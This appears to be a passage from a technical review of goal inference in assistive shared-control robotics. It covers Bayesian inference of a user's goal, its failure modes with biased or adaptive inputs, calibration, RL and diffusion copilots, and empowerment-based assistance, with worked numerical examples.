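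A point estimate can be less sensitive to this mistake, as in the study by Milli and colleagues. In this symmetric example with equal priors, the wrong beta changes the robot's confidence but not which goal is most likely. The advantage is limited, though, because a robot that pursues the most likely goal after one push is also wrong four times in ten.

Biased inputs are worse than noisy ones. Suppose a user who wants the mug has weak leftward movement, so that their inputs register as left 30% of the time, forward 30% and right 40%. With beta = 1, each input lowers the log odds of the mug against the bottle by 0.2 on average. After 50 inputs, the odds are typically about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the bottle. Changing beta doesn't help, because beta sets how much each input counts, not which goal it favours. A "none of these" hypothesis would become more probable than the bottle and stop the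 robot from heading for it, but then a user with a considerable impairment would get no help.

A small modelling error can have the same effect if the robot makes enough observations. Suppose the robot's model makes a forward push 5% more probable for the mug than for the bottle, when in fact it is equally probable for both. If the robot reads the joystick ten times a second and the user holds it forward for ten seconds, the odds in favour of the mug rise from even to 1.05^100, or about 130 to 1. In general, if the log likelihood ratio is wrong by at most ε at each reading, the log odds after n readings are wrong by at most nε, so the possible error is small after a few readings but keeps growing over a long series.

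Forgetting helps limit such errors. With the switching rule that Jain and Argall use for changes of goal, the belief in the mug would level off at about 0.56. Fu and colleagues' system also limits these errors, but its cap of 0.95 allows much higher confidence.

Another approach is to model how people operate a particular device. *Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance* does this for a sip-and-puff interface, which the user controls by inhaling and exhaling through a straw. A neural network learns the timing patterns of a person's sips and puffs, so the robot can assist without a model of how the person pursues a goal. The study included people with spinal cord injuries, who used the interface to steer a robot arm.

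### How well inference works with real interfaces

Jain and Argall first tested how hard the problem is for people. Twelve participants watched replays of 30 movements in which an expert had steered a robot arm towards one of two to four objects. They named the goal as soon as they thought they knew it. Jain and Argall's method, which combines distance with the user's commands, was correct and confident for more of the time than the participants. But the participants more often said they weren't sure, and made fewer wrong predictions than correct ones. Their hesitation may be worth imitating in an assistive robot.

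*Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics* (Jain, 2019) describes a larger study, in which 24 people without motor impairments and six with them steered a robotic arm to fetch objects, pour and put things away. Four of the six had spinal cord injuries, one had muscular dystrophy and one had cerebral palsy. Half of each group used a three-axis joystick, and the other half used a sip-and-puff interface, which controls one direction at a time and needs six modes instead of three. Participants sometimes had to change their goal partway.

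The study compared four ways of inferring the goal. The simplest used only the hand's current distance from each object, and it almost always did worst. A Bayesian method that scored the whole path so far, with no allowance for a change of goal, did best when participants kept to one goal. When they changed it, this method still gave the old goal a high probability. The other two methods included the switching rule. One used only distance, and the other, the combined method, usually did best after a change.

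With the joystick, the whole-path method did worse for the participants with impairments than for the others, even though the joystick gives users control over more directions at once and so should reveal more about their goals. When the participants with impairments kept to one goal, using their joystick commands as well as distance didn't improve the inference either. Jain suggests that limited hand movement or tremor makes the joystick's signals noisier for these users. Three participants are too few to establish this result, but it shows why results from able-bodied volunteers may not apply to users with impairments.

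Jain also fitted beta separately for each person, using a training task. Inference was significantly better with a person's own value than with other people's (p < 0.001). The fitted values were higher for joystick users than for sip-and-puff users. The values can be compared here because the costs were in the same units for both.

### Checking the probabilities

Jain measured the quality of the beliefs by log-loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the robot gave to the true goal. Log-loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. In the example where the robot is 88% sure and right 60% of the time, its log-loss is 0.93. It would score 0.67 if it were 60% sure and 0.69 if it always gave each goal 50%, so by this measure its overconfident belief is worse than no information.

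A belief is calibrated if the goals it gives a probability of 0.60 are right 60% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration matters more as language models come to supply the probabilities. The stated confidence of the vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested did not predict whether they were right, but that test concerned the causes of a robot's failures, not a user's wishes. Yuan and colleagues' example of the user who may be left-handed is more relevant, because there the model was overconfident about what the user wanted.

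Fu and colleagues set their initial weights by how often a language model proposes each goal. That frequency measures the model's consistency and isn't a calibrated probability either. The user's steering can correct a poor initial weight within a few seconds, but a robot that acts on a single sentence gets no such correction. A designer should therefore treat a language model's number as a score and check it against cases where the user's goal is known, preferably with the same user. Conformal prediction is one way to do this.

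### When the robot's own movement counts as evidence

A robot's own help can also make it overconfident. In the earlier example, the mug and the bottle are each 50 cm from the hand, with 30 cm to either side. Suppose the user does nothing, and the robot gives the mug a probability of 0.60 and moves towards it at 10 cm per second. Once a second, the robot updates its belief with a likelihood of exp(−d/10), where d is the hand's distance from the object in centimetres.

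After one second, the hand is 40 cm from the mug and 48 cm from the bottle, and the robot's belief that the user wants the mug rises to 0.77. After two seconds, it is 0.96. All the evidence comes from the robot's own decision to set off. If the user wanted the bottle, the robot now assigns a probability of 0.96 to the wrong goal.

Jain and Argall's method has this weakness in principle, because one of its two likelihoods depends on the hand's distance from each object, which the robot's help also changes. They measured accuracy in trials without assistance, so their results don't show how often the loop occurred. With assistance, participants finished faster and switched modes less often, so the loop can't have ruined the assistance. The user's commands are a second, independent source of evidence, and the user always keeps at least 30% of control.

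Updating on the user's inputs alone, as Javdani and colleagues do, breaks the direct loop but leaves an indirect one. They assume that users don't change their goals or actions in response to the robot's help. But participants in a study by Aronson and Short (2024) noticed when the assistance changed and worked out how to adapt their steering to score as many points as possible. In a second study, in a public space, people managed to pick up a cup with a robot even though its assistance directed them towards wrong goals.

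So a wrong belief doesn't have to ruin the task if the user can overpower the robot. But when users adapt their inputs to the robot, the likelihood's assumptions about those inputs no longer hold. Someone who wants an object straight ahead may push right only because the robot is pulling left, and the robot will count the push as evidence for the bottle. Someone who gives in to the robot provides no evidence of the mistake. Javdani and colleagues mention a model by Nikolaidis and colleagues that estimates how readily each user changes goals in response to the robot, but note that it takes too much computation for continuous movement.

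### Learning to help from success and failure

If the list of goals and the model of the user cause so many errors, a designer might do without both. Some older methods use neither and change the user's input only as much as necessary, for example to avoid a collision or keep a surgical tool on a line. Javdani and colleagues object that these methods generally rely on the user controlling many directions at once, which users of assistive arms usually can't do.

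In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) trained a neural network, which they call a copilot, to assist without any explicit goal. The copilot receives the state of the world and the user's current input, and estimates the long-term reward of each action. The reward combines a rule the designer writes, such as a penalty for tilting, with feedback on whether the attempt succeeded. If users tend to push left when the target is on the left, the copilot can learn that moving left after such a push leads to success.

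The copilot then takes the action closest to the user's input among those it considers good enough. Suppose it values left at 10, forward at 8 and right at 0, and its tolerance is 0.3. An action must then be worth at least 70% of the best one, which is 7. If the user pushes forward, the copilot goes forward, even though left scores higher. If the user pushes right, it also goes forward, because that is the closest acceptable action. With a tolerance of 1 the user has full control, and with 0 the copilot always takes the action it values most. (The values count from the worst action, so that adding a constant to all of them changes nothing.)

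Reddy and colleagues tested this in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags that the copilot can't see. They began with simulated players, each with a different fault.

| Simulated player | Landed alone | Landed with copilot | Crashed alone | Crashed with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to change actions | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Sometimes acts at random | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
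| Steers only sideways | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |

Without a player, the copilot landed at the right place less than 3% of the time. Twelve people then played 30 rounds alone and 30 with the copilot, and all of them landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less with it. Some found it inconsistent, or thought it stabilised the craft too much and slowed the descent. In another test, four people had to land a real drone on a pad with its camera facing a particular object. The copilot flew to the pad, and the user turned the camera, since only the user knew which object it should face.

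Instead of a list of goals, the method uses a reward signal and a lot of training. Training with the simulated players took between 236 and 800 rounds. For the human players, Reddy and colleagues first trained the copilot without a person, then adjusted it with the person's data. A user of an assistive arm could hardly rate hundreds of failed attempts to pick up a pill bottle, so most of the training would have to happen in simulation, where a designer chooses the tasks. If none of those tasks involves glasses, the copilot may be no better prepared for them than a robot whose list of goals omits them.

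A copilot's performance can also depend on the kind of user it trained with. In one test, the player who steers only sideways landed 46% of the time with a copilot trained with that player, but never with one trained with the slow player. A copilot that responds only to the current input also can't combine several ambiguous pushes as a belief does.

Reddy and colleagues recommend Bayesian goal inference over their own method, which does without goals, when the possible goals are known and the model of the user is roughly right. Under those conditions, a version that inferred the landing site by Bayes' rule helped the slow player much more than the version without goals. But it gave the copilot only the most likely site, so the result supports inferring goals but not keeping the whole distribution.

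### Keeping the user's options open

A robot can also help without knowing the user's goal, by increasing the user's influence over what happens next, which researchers call empowerment. If every choice has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the user can bring about within a given time. A user who can reach two things in the kitchen has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. If the robot opens a cupboard and puts six more things within reach, the user has log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

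Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants with this aim in *AvE* and compared them with assistants that infer goals. The assistants trained with this aim did better when the goal was ambiguous or missing from the list. Because empowerment is hard to compute for continuous movement, they also used a simpler measure based on how widely the results of random actions spread, and tested it with people in a simulated steering task. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) estimate empowerment with learned representations of future states, which let them apply the approach to the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

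This approach suits users' desire for control, and it avoids the worst result of a wrong belief, which is a robot that closes off what the user wanted. But it counts options without weighing their value, so bringing ten spice jars within reach scores higher than bringing one essential medicine. It also gives the robot little incentive to finish a task. In front of the mug and the bottle, the robot would move the hand forward, like a robot that averages over goals. Once the hand is between them, the user has two options. Grasping the mug would leave only one, so the robot would tend to keep the hand where it is, even if the user has pushed left five times.

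### Copilots that imitate experts

Diffusion copilots learn how to help from demonstrations. As described earlier, the system adds noise to the user's action, and a model trained on experts' actions removes it. *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) applies this method to handing over control of a car. The amount of noise determines how much the copilot takes over, from a small correction of the driver's plan to full control.

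The copilot corrects little when little noise is added to the user's action, but with a lot of noise, its correction can go against what the user wanted. Suppose experts between the mug and the bottle always push fully left (−1), towards the mug, or fully right (+1), towards the bottle, and an unsteady user who wants the mug manages only −0.2. Assume for simplicity that the model replaces the noisy action with the nearest expert one. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 then produces a push towards the bottle 2% of the time, and a standard deviation of 0.5 raises this to 34%.

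The calculation is close to Bayesian inference. The expert's actions serve as the prior, and the noise level, like beta, sets how much weight the system gives the user's input. At least in this simple form, the copilot does not accumulate evidence from one push to the next, so five weak pushes to the left count as no stronger evidence than one.

*FlashBack* (2025) reports that existing diffusion copilots can be too slow for real-time control and can produce actions that ignore the user's input. It proposes a faster kind of generative model, a consistency model, to address both problems, again without a list of goals. In *Diffusion-SAFE*, the copilot plans from observations alone, but a second model still predicts what the driver intends and decides when the risk is high enough to intervene.

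Fu and colleagues consider goal-free methods effective at improving how individual actions are carried out. This helps someone whose hand shakes, and the robot doesn't need to know why they are reaching. It helps less when the effort comes from the length of the task, because a copilot that only corrects the current action still needs the user to supply the next one. The demonstrations used to train the copilot also limit what it can do. If the experts only reached for mugs and bottles, it may steer a user who wants the glasses towards the mug, and it has no "none of these" hypothesis to indicate that something is wrong.
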